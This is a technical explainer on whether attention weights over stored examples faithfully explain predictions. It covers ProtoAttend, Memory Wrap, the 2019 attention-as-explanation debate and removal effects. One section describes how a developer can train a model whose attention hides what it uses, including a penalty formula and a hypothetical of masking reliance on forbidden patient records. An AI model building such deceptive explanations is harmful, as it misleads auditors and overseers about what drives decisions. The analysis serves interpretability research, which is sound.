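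Arık and Pfister sometimes also add a sparsity term to the loss, which is the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_n a_n \ln a_n$. This entropy is the logarithm of the perplexity that Miftachov and colleagues used to measure how widely a vote is spread. The entropy falls to zero when one example has all the weight.

The next table gives the accuracy of each version and the median number of prototypes that together hold half the weight.

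| Dataset | Ordinary network | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsemax with sparsity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.70% | 99.66%, 365 prototypes | 99.69%, 2 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.74% | 94.42%, 712 | 94.42%, 4 | 94.47%, 1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.97% | 91.69%, 317 | 91.44%, 5 | 91.26%, 2 |
| DBPedia (short texts) | 98.25% | 98.20%, 63 | 97.74%, 2 | – |
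| Census income | 85.68% | 85.64%, 2,263 | 85.58%, 20 | 85.41%, 3 |

The census task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With softmax, 95 per cent of the weight is spread over 12,419 of the 15,360 people in the database, too many to be useful as a list. Sparsemax reduces this to 67 people, and the sparsity term reduces it to 7. The model is never more than 0.71 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in the table. Arık and Pfister warn that restricting the model to one or two prototypes can make the prototypes worse, because the model may rely on features that people don't find meaningful.

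They describe these counts as the number of prototypes that make up half of "the decision". The counts are based on weight, though, and in a model with blended encodings, an example's contribution to the decision depends on more than its weight.

### Why weight and contribution differ

Because the readout is linear, the total score for class $c$ at $\alpha = 1$ is a sum with one term for each stored example:

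$$z_c = b_c + \sum_n a_n\,(w_c \cdot v_n)$$

The vector $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ belong to the readout. The product $w_c \cdot v_n$ is example $n$'s score for class $c$, and the example contributes that score times its weight.

Suppose that P and Q have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and scores of 0.5 and 2.0 for the class "boot". P adds $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ to the total for that class, and Q adds $0.4 \times 2.0 = 0.80$. P ranks first by weight but contributes only 27 per cent of their combined 1.10.

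In the journal version, Arık and Pfister argue that since the readout is linear, an example plays a bigger role as its weight grows. This is true of a single example whose class score stays fixed, but it doesn't follow that an example with more weight than another plays a bigger role.

Contributions to one class can also mislead, since the prediction depends on the differences between classes. Suppose Q scores 1.9 for "sandal", almost as much as for "boot", while P scores −0.5. Q then adds only $0.4 \times (2.0 - 1.9) = 0.04$ to the lead of "boot" over "sandal", while P adds $0.6 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.60$. P therefore matters more to the choice of "boot" over "sandal", even though Q contributes more to the "boot" score. An explanation of that choice should use each example's contribution to the difference between the two scores.

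The query and the stored examples share an encoder and a value layer, so $w_c \cdot v_n + b_c$ is the score for class $c$ that the model would give stored example $n$ if it classified that example by itself at $\alpha = 0$. At $\alpha = 1$, the model's scores for the query are the weighted average of its scores for the stored examples. This resembles a weighted vote, with the model's outputs in place of the labels. If the model misclassifies a stored boot as a sandal, that picture counts towards "sandal" even though its label is "boot".

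### Vector lengths and norm-based analysis

An example's class score depends on the length and direction of its value vector. ProtoAttend constrains the length with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, show that the resulting vectors all have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of components.

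ProtoAttend's values for MNIST have 64 components, so layer normalisation gives them a length of 8. If $w_c$ has length 0.5, a class score is 4 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it lies between −4 and 4. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees and a score of 2.0 to an angle of 60 degrees, so the case of P and Q can occur with normalised values. Layer normalisation prevents an example from dominating merely because its vector is long, but it does not fix the vector's direction. The lengths also need not be exactly equal, because the usual definition, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) sets out, ends by multiplying each component by a learned number and adding another.

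Differences in vector length matter more in ordinary Transformers. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that ranking words by attention weight ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. Their norm-based analysis measures the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_n f(x_n) \rVert$, so a large weight on a very short vector counts for little. Here $a_n$ is the attention weight and $f(x_n)$ is the value vector after the head's output map.

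Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, an early Transformer language model with 144 attention heads. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. They found that the marker tends to have a short vector where its weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. Common words also contribute less because their vectors tend to be shorter than those of rare words. Vector length has a correlation of 0.75 with a word's rarity, while the weights have almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

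Norm-based analysis would help less with ProtoAttend. If all the values have the same length, ranking examples by the norm of their weighted values gives the same order as ranking them by weight, so P stays above Q. The norm measures how much an example affects the blended encoding, but not which class that effect favours. With a linear readout, the norm is unnecessary because each example's exact contribution to the class scores can be computed.

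### Correct predictions from examples of the wrong class

Arık and Pfister trained ProtoAttend with softmax attention and several versions of the loss on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. "Matching weight" in the table is the confidence score (the share of the weight on examples with the predicted label) averaged over correct predictions.

| Training loss | Accuracy from the input alone, $\alpha=0$ (%) | Accuracy from the prototypes alone, $\alpha=1$ (%) | Matching weight |
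|---|---|---|---|
| $L(0)$ | 94.28 | 13.13 | 0.029 |
| $L(1)$ | 10.92 | 94.21 | 0.103 |
| $L(0.5)$ | 94.01 | 94.25 | 0.927 |
| $L(0)+L(1)$ | 94.37 | 94.38 | 0.931 |
| $L(0)+L(0.5)+L(1)$ | 94.37 | 94.45 | 0.928 |

When trained with $L(1)$ alone, which uses only the prototype path, the model classifies 94.21 per cent of the pictures correctly. Yet on those correct predictions, only about a tenth of the weight falls on examples with the predicted label. Weights assigned without regard to the labels would give about the same share, since the ten classes are equal in size. A user who asked why the model classified a picture as a sandal might therefore be shown examples from another class, such as shirts.

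This is possible because $L(1)$ depends only on the final answer, so the readout doesn't have to treat the encoding of a stored shirt as evidence for "shirt". Suppose the model puts its weight on stored shirts when the input is a sandal, on stored bags when the input is a shirt, and so on through the classes. The readout can learn to answer "sandal" for a blend of shirt encodings and "shirt" for a blend of bag encodings. Every prediction is then correct even though every prototype belongs to the wrong class. Arık and Pfister mention in a footnote that a model could reach perfect accuracy by giving weight to some other predetermined, arbitrary class.

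Such a scheme would also explain the 10.92 per cent accuracy from the input alone, because the readout would assign a sandal's own encoding to some other class. If the classes were reassigned at random, an average of one in ten would keep its own examples, and both the matching weight and the accuracy from the input alone would be near 10 per cent. The model might instead be blending several classes in different proportions, which these averages cannot rule out. A weighted vote can't work like this, because a stored shirt can only add to the vote for "shirt".

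Adding $L(0)$ prevents the model from reassigning classes, because the readout must now classify each training picture correctly from its own value. The stored examples come from the same training set and pass through the same encoder, so the readout must also treat a stored shirt as a shirt. To classify a sandal correctly at $\alpha = 1$, the model therefore has to put most of the weight on sandals, and the matching weight rises to about 0.93. Training on the half-and-half mixture, $L(0.5)$, has the same effect. Arık and Pfister chose the sum of all three losses because it sometimes produced prototypes that looked slightly better.

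Accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ hardly changes, rising from 94.21 to 94.45 per cent. A developer who checked only accuracy would not know whether the prototypes came from the right class.

Training with the combined loss also makes the model predict almost equally well without the prototypes. Its accuracy from the input alone is 94.37 per cent, a difference of eight pictures in the test set of 10,000. This makes it harder to call the prototypes the basis of the decision, because the encoder may in effect determine the class before the model uses any examples.

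### Confidence scores and noisy labels

For the model with the combined loss, Arık and Pfister report an average confidence score of 0.928 on correct predictions and 0.047 on wrong ones. They take the gap as evidence that the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. But 0.047 is suspiciously low, because the readout classifies most stored pictures as members of their own class, so a class with 5 per cent of the weight should hardly ever be predicted.

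Both figures may be totals divided by the size of the whole test set, instead of averages within each group. Dividing them by the shares of correct and wrong predictions gives about 0.98 and 0.85, a much smaller gap. The model trained with $L(0)$ alone fits this explanation. Its attention was not trained, so its confidence should be the same whether it is right or wrong, and the same correction to its figures of 0.029 and 0.194 gives 0.22 in both cases. The matching weight of the model trained with $L(1)$ would change only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the argument about wrong-class prototypes holds with or without the correction.

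The evidence that the score is useful is better. If ProtoAttend makes no prediction for the 0.45 per cent of MNIST cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest falls to 0.21 per cent, which matched a leading result of the time. On DBPedia, leaving out 3 per cent of cases lowers the error rate to 0.91 per cent. Softmax suits this purpose better than sparsemax because a score that draws on many examples can take more values.

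Arık and Pfister also tested training data with wrong labels. When 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, ProtoAttend with sparsemax and the sparsity term reached 60.50 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.02 per cent for an ordinary network. When 40 per cent were wrong, the accuracies were 80.04 and 77.47 per cent. These comparisons used the methods and fairly small networks of 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest.

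### The evidence that the prototypes are explanations

Arık and Pfister compared ProtoAttend's prototypes with the examples chosen by influence functions and representer points, two methods that estimate how training examples affect a prediction. They placed the pictures side by side and judged by eye that ProtoAttend's were more relevant. The prototypes for zebras and Dalmatians share the query image's pattern, and those for chimpanzees share its body shape and background. Arık and Pfister concede that the results for bats, otters and wolves are less satisfying, and that prototypes for skin-cancer images are worse on average than those for other datasets.

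The comparison doesn't show that ProtoAttend's explanations are more faithful, because it is based on how closely the chosen examples resemble the query. Influence functions are meant to find training examples that changed the network's behaviour, and those examples may look nothing like the query.

The user study in the journal version also measures how convincing the pictures are. Seven people saw a picture and the model's prediction, then rated how much an extra picture helped explain the predicted class.

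| Extra picture | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| ProtoAttend's top prototype | 4.33 |
| Random picture from the predicted class | 3.97 |
| Random picture from any class | 1.33 |

The top prototype scores 3.00 points higher than a random picture from any class, and a random picture from the predicted class scores 2.64 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore comes from showing the predicted class, which requires no attention weights. The remaining 0.36 points are a modest gain in plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

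The model trained with $L(1)$ shows that such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. Raters would presumably dislike its prototypes, which mostly come from the wrong classes. But at $\alpha = 1$, its predictions depend on the blended encoding of those prototypes as fully as the predictions of the model with better-looking prototypes depend on theirs.

### Memory Wrap

*Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) proposed a similar extension for image classifiers. The model compares the query with a memory of 100 randomly drawn training images by applying sparsemax to the cosine similarities between the query's encoding and theirs. It uses the resulting weights to blend the memory images' encodings, then concatenates the blend with the query's encoding and passes the result through a small non-linear network.

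The memory helps most when training data is scarce. With 1,000 training pictures of house numbers, one standard network reached 42.71 per cent accuracy on its own and 66.93 per cent with Memory Wrap. A version whose readout received only the blended encoding reached 60.60 per cent.

Because the readout is non-linear, there is no unique way to divide a prediction among the stored examples. Suppose a unit in the readout outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 0.5, and two examples each supply an input of 0.5. The unit outputs 0.5. Removing either example's input reduces the output to zero, so each example appears responsible for all of it, and the two contributions add up to 1, twice the actual output. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that a linear layer would make each example's contribution easier to inspect, but they chose the non-linear network because it trained more reliably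 at the high learning rates in their comparison.

Explanation accuracy is meant to check whether the weights are meaningful. It is the percentage of queries for which the stored image with the largest weight, classified as if it were a new query, gets the same prediction as the original query. On house numbers, with 5,000 training pictures, it was 94.56 per cent.

However, a model could do well on this measure without using its memory. Sparsemax gives the most weight to the stored image whose encoding is most similar to the query's, and a classifier usually gives the same label to images with similar encodings. The measure therefore shows that the top example and the query have similar encodings, but not whether that example affected the prediction.

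They also found that when the model assigned the top example to a different class from the query, its prediction for the query was correct only 49.02 per cent of the time, compared with 88.68 per cent overall. A user could treat such a mismatch as a warning, much like a low confidence score in ProtoAttend, without assuming that the example caused the prediction.

### Fixed prototypes and deletion tests

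ProtoAttend requires a large database and a lot of memory during training. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, avoid this by selecting one fixed set of training images for all queries. In the simplest version of their model, a class score is a sum of the query's similarities to these images, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. Here too, the image with the highest weight may not contribute the most to the prediction, since the most similar image may have a small coefficient. Chong and colleagues also argue that when examples are found by an ordinary similarity search and play no part in the prediction, there is no guarantee that the model treats them and the query alike.

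Recent work on interpretable models tests faithfulness more directly, by deleting what the explanation identifies as important. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) describes an image classifier that selects parts of each picture and predicts from those. The researchers check the selected parts by deleting and inserting them. *FaCT* (2025) splits each class score into contributions from learned concepts. Deleting concepts in order of contribution reduced accuracy faster than deleting them in the order set by other measures of importance.

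These tests concern parts of the input or internal concepts. Even Eisenberg and colleagues, whose TICL³ method depends on retrieved rows, delete features rather than rows in their tests.

The same kind of test would suit ProtoAttend. One could delete stored pictures in order of weight, repeat the test in order of contribution, and see which order reduces the predicted class's lead faster. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that a test use only interventions of a kind that training covered. Deletion would meet this requirement because ProtoAttend trains with a different random sample of stored examples at every step. With sparsemax, most MNIST queries would need only a few deletions, because five prototypes typically hold 95 per cent of the weight.

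## What the dispute over attention as explanation shows about stored examples

The dispute began in 2019 with models that classify texts. In these models, a recurrent network reads a text word by word and gives each word an encoding that also carries information from other words. The model bases its prediction on an average of these encodings, weighted by attention. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction. The arguments against this practice rest on assumptions about words, and not all of these assumptions hold for stored examples.

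### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

They trained models on tasks such as judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about short stories. Besides attention, they measured each word's importance in two other ways. One was the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input. The other was the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared each resulting ranking with attention's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.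 Ranges in the table cover the two classes.

| Task | τ with gradients, recurrent encoder | τ with deletion, recurrent encoder | τ with gradients, each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

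With a recurrent encoder, agreement was modest at best. It was much better when the encoder processed each word separately.

To test the other condition, Jain and Wallace kept the word encodings fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one film review, which the model rated almost certainly negative, the median change was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

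The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as diabetic, where changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few highly indicative words. For the other cases, they conclude that nobody can say the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words. They acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not a "ground truth" and that a trained attention step might never produce the adversarial weights.

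### Erasing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored what the encoder had done and asked only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention step by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the readout again. Without the rescaling, the blended encoding would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training.

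Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. In the main version, the last attention step covered whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. It nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random sentence did, so the weights were informative. But the difference was often tiny, even when the top sentence had far more weight than the random one.

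Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time until the predicted class changed. They ordered the erasures either by attention weight or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. Some models that attended to hundreds of words kept their prediction until most of the words were erased.

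The encoder again made a large difference. Predictions changed after fewer erasures when it mixed only neighbouring words than when it was recurrent, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without one, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across the encodings of many others, so erasing one encoding removes little of it. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace found better agreement when the encoder processed words separately.

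### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the argument from alternative weights. In a trained model, the attention step computes the weights, and its parameters are learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this step and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one, so finding another doesn't make the first false.

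They proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the same model with uniform attention weights. On the task of telling world news from business news, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that this task and the one with hockey and baseball posts could not settle the dispute, since learned attention weights barely helped the models. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

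Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights barely changed on short film reviews. They varied a great deal on medical notes about patients without diabetes, so the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less remarkable.

They then trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This is harder than searching text by text, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. The adversary still succeeded on all four remaining tasks. On IMDB, for example, it scored 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, with an average divergence of 0.405 between the two models' attention weights. For the same change in predictions, the attention weights could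 not move as far as in the earlier search, but they could still move a long way.

The last test gave the weights to a simpler model, which processes each word separately and must use those weights to average the results.

| Task | F1 with uniform weights | F1 with the original model's weights | F1 with the adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
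| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model on every task, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the original weights capture something real about which words matter. But a word can be useful for a task without being what a particular model relied on, so the test is weak evidence of whether the weights are faithful to the original model. They accept that their adversaries should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, but they are more open to attention as a plausible one.

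### Different weights with the same vote

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the 2019 dispute relied mainly on experiments. For a weighted vote, algebra is enough to determine whether different weights can give the same prediction.

Suppose there are $N$ stored examples in $C$ classes, with at least one example in each class, and softmax gives them the weights $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Now change each weight from $a_n$ to $a_n + \delta_n$. The votes for the classes all stay the same exactly when the changes cancel within every class:

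$$\sum_{n \text{ in class } c} \delta_n = 0 \quad \text{for } c = 1, \dots, C.$$

These are $C$ equations in $N$ unknowns. Each example belongs to only one class, so no unknown appears in two equations and the equations are independent. Their solutions therefore form a space of $N - C$ dimensions. The new weights still sum to one because the changes cancel. Softmax weights are all above zero, so small changes in either direction keep them non-negative. The sets of weights that give the same prediction therefore form an $(N-C)$-dimensional family.

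For the five patients, the family has three dimensions. The table shows two of its members beside the weights that the model computed.

| Stored patient | Label | Computed weight | Most of A's weight moved to B | Each class's weight on one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ill | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | ill | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | well | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | well | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| E | well | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
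| **Vote for "ill"** | | **0.65** | **0.65** | **0.65** |

In the last column, 70 per cent of the weight has moved to a different patient, but the prediction is the same. With Kalfon's 200 training patients in two classes, the family of weightings that give the same prediction has 198 dimensions.

The same counting applies to the text classifiers. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single number. If the readout is linear before its final squashing function, new weights only have to preserve that number and sum to one. That leaves 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary, so alternative weights were certain to exist. Jain and Wallace's experiments showed how different from the originals they could be.

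The result shows that a model's behaviour doesn't determine its attention weights. Someone who sees only a 0.65 probability of illness can't tell whether A or B had more weight, even if they know every stored patient's label. The result also undermines the claim that the model would have predicted something else if it had attended less to A, because the prediction depends on where the weight goes. Moving 0.35 from A to B leaves the probability at 0.65, but moving it to C lowers the probability to 0.30.

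The result does not undermine a report of the weights the model computed. For a given query and set of stored examples, a trained model computes one set of weights, and in this case A supplied 0.40 of the 0.65. The other sets in the family would give the same output, but the model did not use them.

This also means shuffling the weights is a poor test of a weighted vote. Swapping the weights of A and B can't affect the prediction, but swapping those of A and E reduces the probability of illness from 0.65 to 0.30. A random shuffle mixes both kinds of change. If most stored examples share a label, the shuffle may have little effect on the prediction even though the weights describe the vote exactly.

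### Correlation and erasure with stored examples

In arguing from correlation, Jain and Wallace assume that gradients or deletion show what really matters. In a weighted vote with numeric labels, one such measure matches the weights exactly. The gradient of the prediction with respect to example $n$'s label in the final sum is the weight $a_n$, so raising the label there by a small amount raises the prediction by $a_n$ times that amount.

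Taking gradients with respect to a stored patient's features, or deleting the patient and rerunning the whole model, also captures effects that pass through the encoder. ModernNCA and ProtoAttend encode each stored example separately, as the text models whose weights agreed well with gradients did with each word. In TabPFN-3 and SoftKNN-ICL, the stored rows exchange information over many layers before the vote, much as words do in a recurrent network. By analogy, the weights should be a better guide to the effect of deleting an example in ModernNCA than in TabPFN-3, but the text experiments don't test this.

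The erasure argument rests on the assumption that removing the reason for a decision should change the decision, which fails when there are many similar reasons. If 100 patients with the same disease share most of the attention weight equally, erasing any one of them leaves the predicted class unchanged. This is consistent with the weights, which indicated that no single patient was decisive. An unchanged class is evidence against the weights only when they indicated that the erased example was decisive. Because stored examples of one class often support the same prediction, the change in probability is a more informative measure than whether the class changes.

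### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a model to produce misleading weights. They chose a set $I$ of "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L' = L - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{n \in I} a_n\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the words in $I$ receive no weight, and it grows without limit as their share of the total weight approaches 1. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

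In one task, a recurrent model had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, which the researchers had selected so that gender was a useful clue. The model was right 96.4 per cent of the time and gave half its attention to words that reveal gender. With those words removed from the biographies, accuracy was 93.3 per cent. When the words were left in but training penalised attention to them, their share of the attention fell below 0.01 per cent. Accuracy was 96.7 per cent, which suggests that the model was still using gender.

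To find out how, the team took a simpler task, identifying a person's gender from a biography, and set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent model was still right more than 99 per cent of the time, because its encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent. It had been relying on the tiny remaining weights and had made the pronouns' vectors much longer to compensate.

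The weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 per cent of the original model's predictions and for none of the manipulated model's. They gave the highlighting 3.00 out of 4 for how well it captured the original model's reasons and 2.67 for the manipulated model's.

A developer could try the same with stored examples. Suppose a hospital must not use the records of patients who have withdrawn their consent. The developer penalises attention to those records instead of deleting them, then presents the low weights as evidence of compliance. The model may still be able to use the records, depending on its design.

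A model that blends encodings could lengthen the records' value vectors. An attention weight of 0.01 on a vector 40 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.40 on the original vector. ProtoAttend largely prevents this by normalising the vectors. A weighted vote prevents it completely, because the values are fixed labels and a weight of 0.01 can add only 0.01 to a vote.

In TabPFN-3 and similar models, a stored example can still affect a prediction through the encoder. If using A's record is forbidden, the model could give A no weight and shift A's share of the vote to B, while A still affects how B is encoded. The table of weights would be correct about the vote, but a reader who concluded from it that A played no part would be wrong.

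Such a manipulation might reduce accuracy very little. In the text experiments, simple models sometimes lost accuracy when the penalty discouraged attention to essential words. In a vote, however, weight can move from a forbidden example to another with the same label without changing the prediction. The new weights are not necessarily misleading, because if the model encodes every example separately and never trained on A, a weight of zero does mean that A did not contribute to the prediction. A basic Matching Network given pictures of unfamiliar classes meets both conditions.

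### How researchers test attention weights now

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. It notes that most early studies used encoder models for classification, and it studies language models that generate text. It shifts 16 to 24 per cent of the attention between tokens and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a broader move from looking at attention patterns to intervening on them. They see attention weights as a partial signal that can suggest hypotheses but needs causal tests.

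Other researchers use the weights as one part of an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) proposes building them into established explanation methods, and cites an earlier method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Serrano and Smith had erased items in order of the same product, which often changed the model's decision with slightly fewer removals than ordering by the gradient alone.

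Three tests are easy to confuse because all of them involve changing or removing something that the model attends to.

| Test | What the researcher does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Masking and renormalising | Sets chosen weights to zero and rescales the others | How much the output depends on those items at this attention step |
| Uniform weights | Gives every item the same weight | Whether the differences between weights matter at all |
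| Rank correlation with removal effects | Removes items one at a time and compares the effects with the weights | Whether items with larger weights tend to matter more |

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, applied the masking and renormalising test to a model that forecasts measurements such as heart rate and blood chemistry. The model attends to the most recent values of 37 clinical variables. Masking the three variables with the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, a large increase for a model whose error is normally about 0.002. Masking the three with the smallest weights changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

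The top variables clearly matter, but the comparison is less demanding than it looks. If three variables have almost no weight, removing them and rescaling the rest can hardly change the average. Removing the top three can also create blends unlike any in training. In one of the paper's examples, a creatinine forecast, the top three hold 91 per cent of the weight, so removing them would multiply the remaining weights by about eleven. A harder test would compare removing variables in order of weight with removing them in other orders, as Serrano and Smith did. The model also adds each variable's last measured value directly to its forecast, so the attention weights can explain only the correction to that value.

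**Uniform weights.** This test shows whether a model's performance depends on weighting items differently, but not which items mattered. It works for text classifiers because the average of a review's word encodings still depends on the review. In a weighted vote, uniform weights always return the class frequencies. With the five patients, every query would get a 0.40 probability of illness. Any vote that classifies well must therefore depend on its weights. The test is more informative for models that also use their stored examples in other ways.

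Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a detector of fake speech that attends to 13 layers of a pretrained speech network. The attention map was highly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 when Won recomputed it from random resamples of the recordings. Won then removed each layer from the attention step in turn and measured how much the error rate rose.

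For replayed recordings of real speech, removing layers with larger weights tended to do more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. Removing the whole attention branch raised the error rate on replayed speech from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent. The detector did not need the branch for synthetic speech, which may be why the weights showed no clear relationship to the harm from removing layers. ProtoAttend's weights could be similarly uninformative, since it is almost equally accurate with and without its prototypes. Listing the same ten patients every time makes a tool reproducible, but doesn't show that its prediction depended on them.

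Rank correlation can be misleading when there are many stored examples. Most of them may have tiny weights and tiny effects, in which case their order is largely noise. The correlation over thousands of examples could then be low even if weights and effects match closely for the few that matter, so it makes sense to report the top examples separately.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposed testing written explanations by whether they make a model easier to predict. Across 18 language models, the explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the errors that other models made in predicting answers to similar questions. One could test a list of prototypes similarly, by checking whether people who see it are better at predicting the model's output for a slightly different patient.

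Both 2026 attention studies intervened only on the attention step. Joshi and Hauskrecht left the encodings unchanged, and Won left each removed layer in a separate average that also feeds the classifier. Their results therefore describe what an item contributes through attention, which can differ from its total effect. For example, masking the pronouns in Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent model had almost no effect on accuracy, but models trained and tested on biographies without pronouns did far worse. Measuring the total effect of a stored example in a tabular foundation model means deleting its row from the table and running every layer again.

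## What changes when a stored example is removed

People who look at attention weights often want to know what the model would have predicted without a particular stored example. The removal effect is the change in the prediction, or in its loss, when someone deletes that example and reruns the model with the same parameters.

A stored example can affect a prediction in three ways. Its label or value vector enters the final average. If the query or other stored examples attend to it in earlier layers, it changes their encodings. If the model was trained on it, it helped set the parameters. The attention weight reflects only the contribution to the final average. Deleting the example and rerunning every layer also captures its effect on the other encodings, but removing its effect on the parameters requires retraining the model without it.

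Not every model is open to all three effects.

| Model | Enters the final average | Changes other encodings | Shaped the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Matching Network, unfamiliar classes | Yes | No | No |
| ModernNCA and ProtoAttend | Yes | No | Yes |
| TabPFN-3 classifier and SoftKNN-ICL | Yes | Yes | No, because they trained on synthetic tables |

### Deleting one vote

The simplest case is a weighted vote in which deleting an example leaves the other examples' scores unchanged. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of a class and $a_i$ the weight of example $i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has that class and 0 otherwise.

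Deleting example $i$ takes the share $a_i$ out of the total by which softmax divides, so every other weight grows from $a_n$ to $a_n/(1-a_i)$. The example's own vote, $a_i y_i$, disappears. The new probability $p'$ and the removal effect are therefore

$$p' = \frac{p - a_i y_i}{1-a_i}, \qquad p' - p = \frac{a_i\,(p-y_i)}{1-a_i}.$$

Anyone who has the weights and labels can work this out without rerunning the model. For the five patients, with a 0.65 probability of illness, it gives these results:

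| Patient removed | Label | Weight | New probability of illness | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ill | 0.40 | 0.417 | −0.233 |
| B | ill | 0.25 | 0.533 | −0.117 |
| C | well | 0.20 | 0.813 | +0.163 |
| D | well | 0.10 | 0.722 | +0.072 |
| E | well | 0.05 | 0.684 | +0.034 |

Removing A changes the predicted class to "well", but removing B does not. With two classes, removing an example of the winning class changes the prediction only if the example's weight is greater than that class's lead, which here is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

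C has a larger effect than B despite its smaller weight because the effect also depends on the factor $p - y_i$, whose size is $1-p = 0.35$ for a patient labelled ill and $p = 0.65$ for a patient labelled well. Within a class, the example with more weight always has the larger removal effect. Between classes, an example with less weight can have the larger effect, since the factor is larger for examples that disagree with the prediction.

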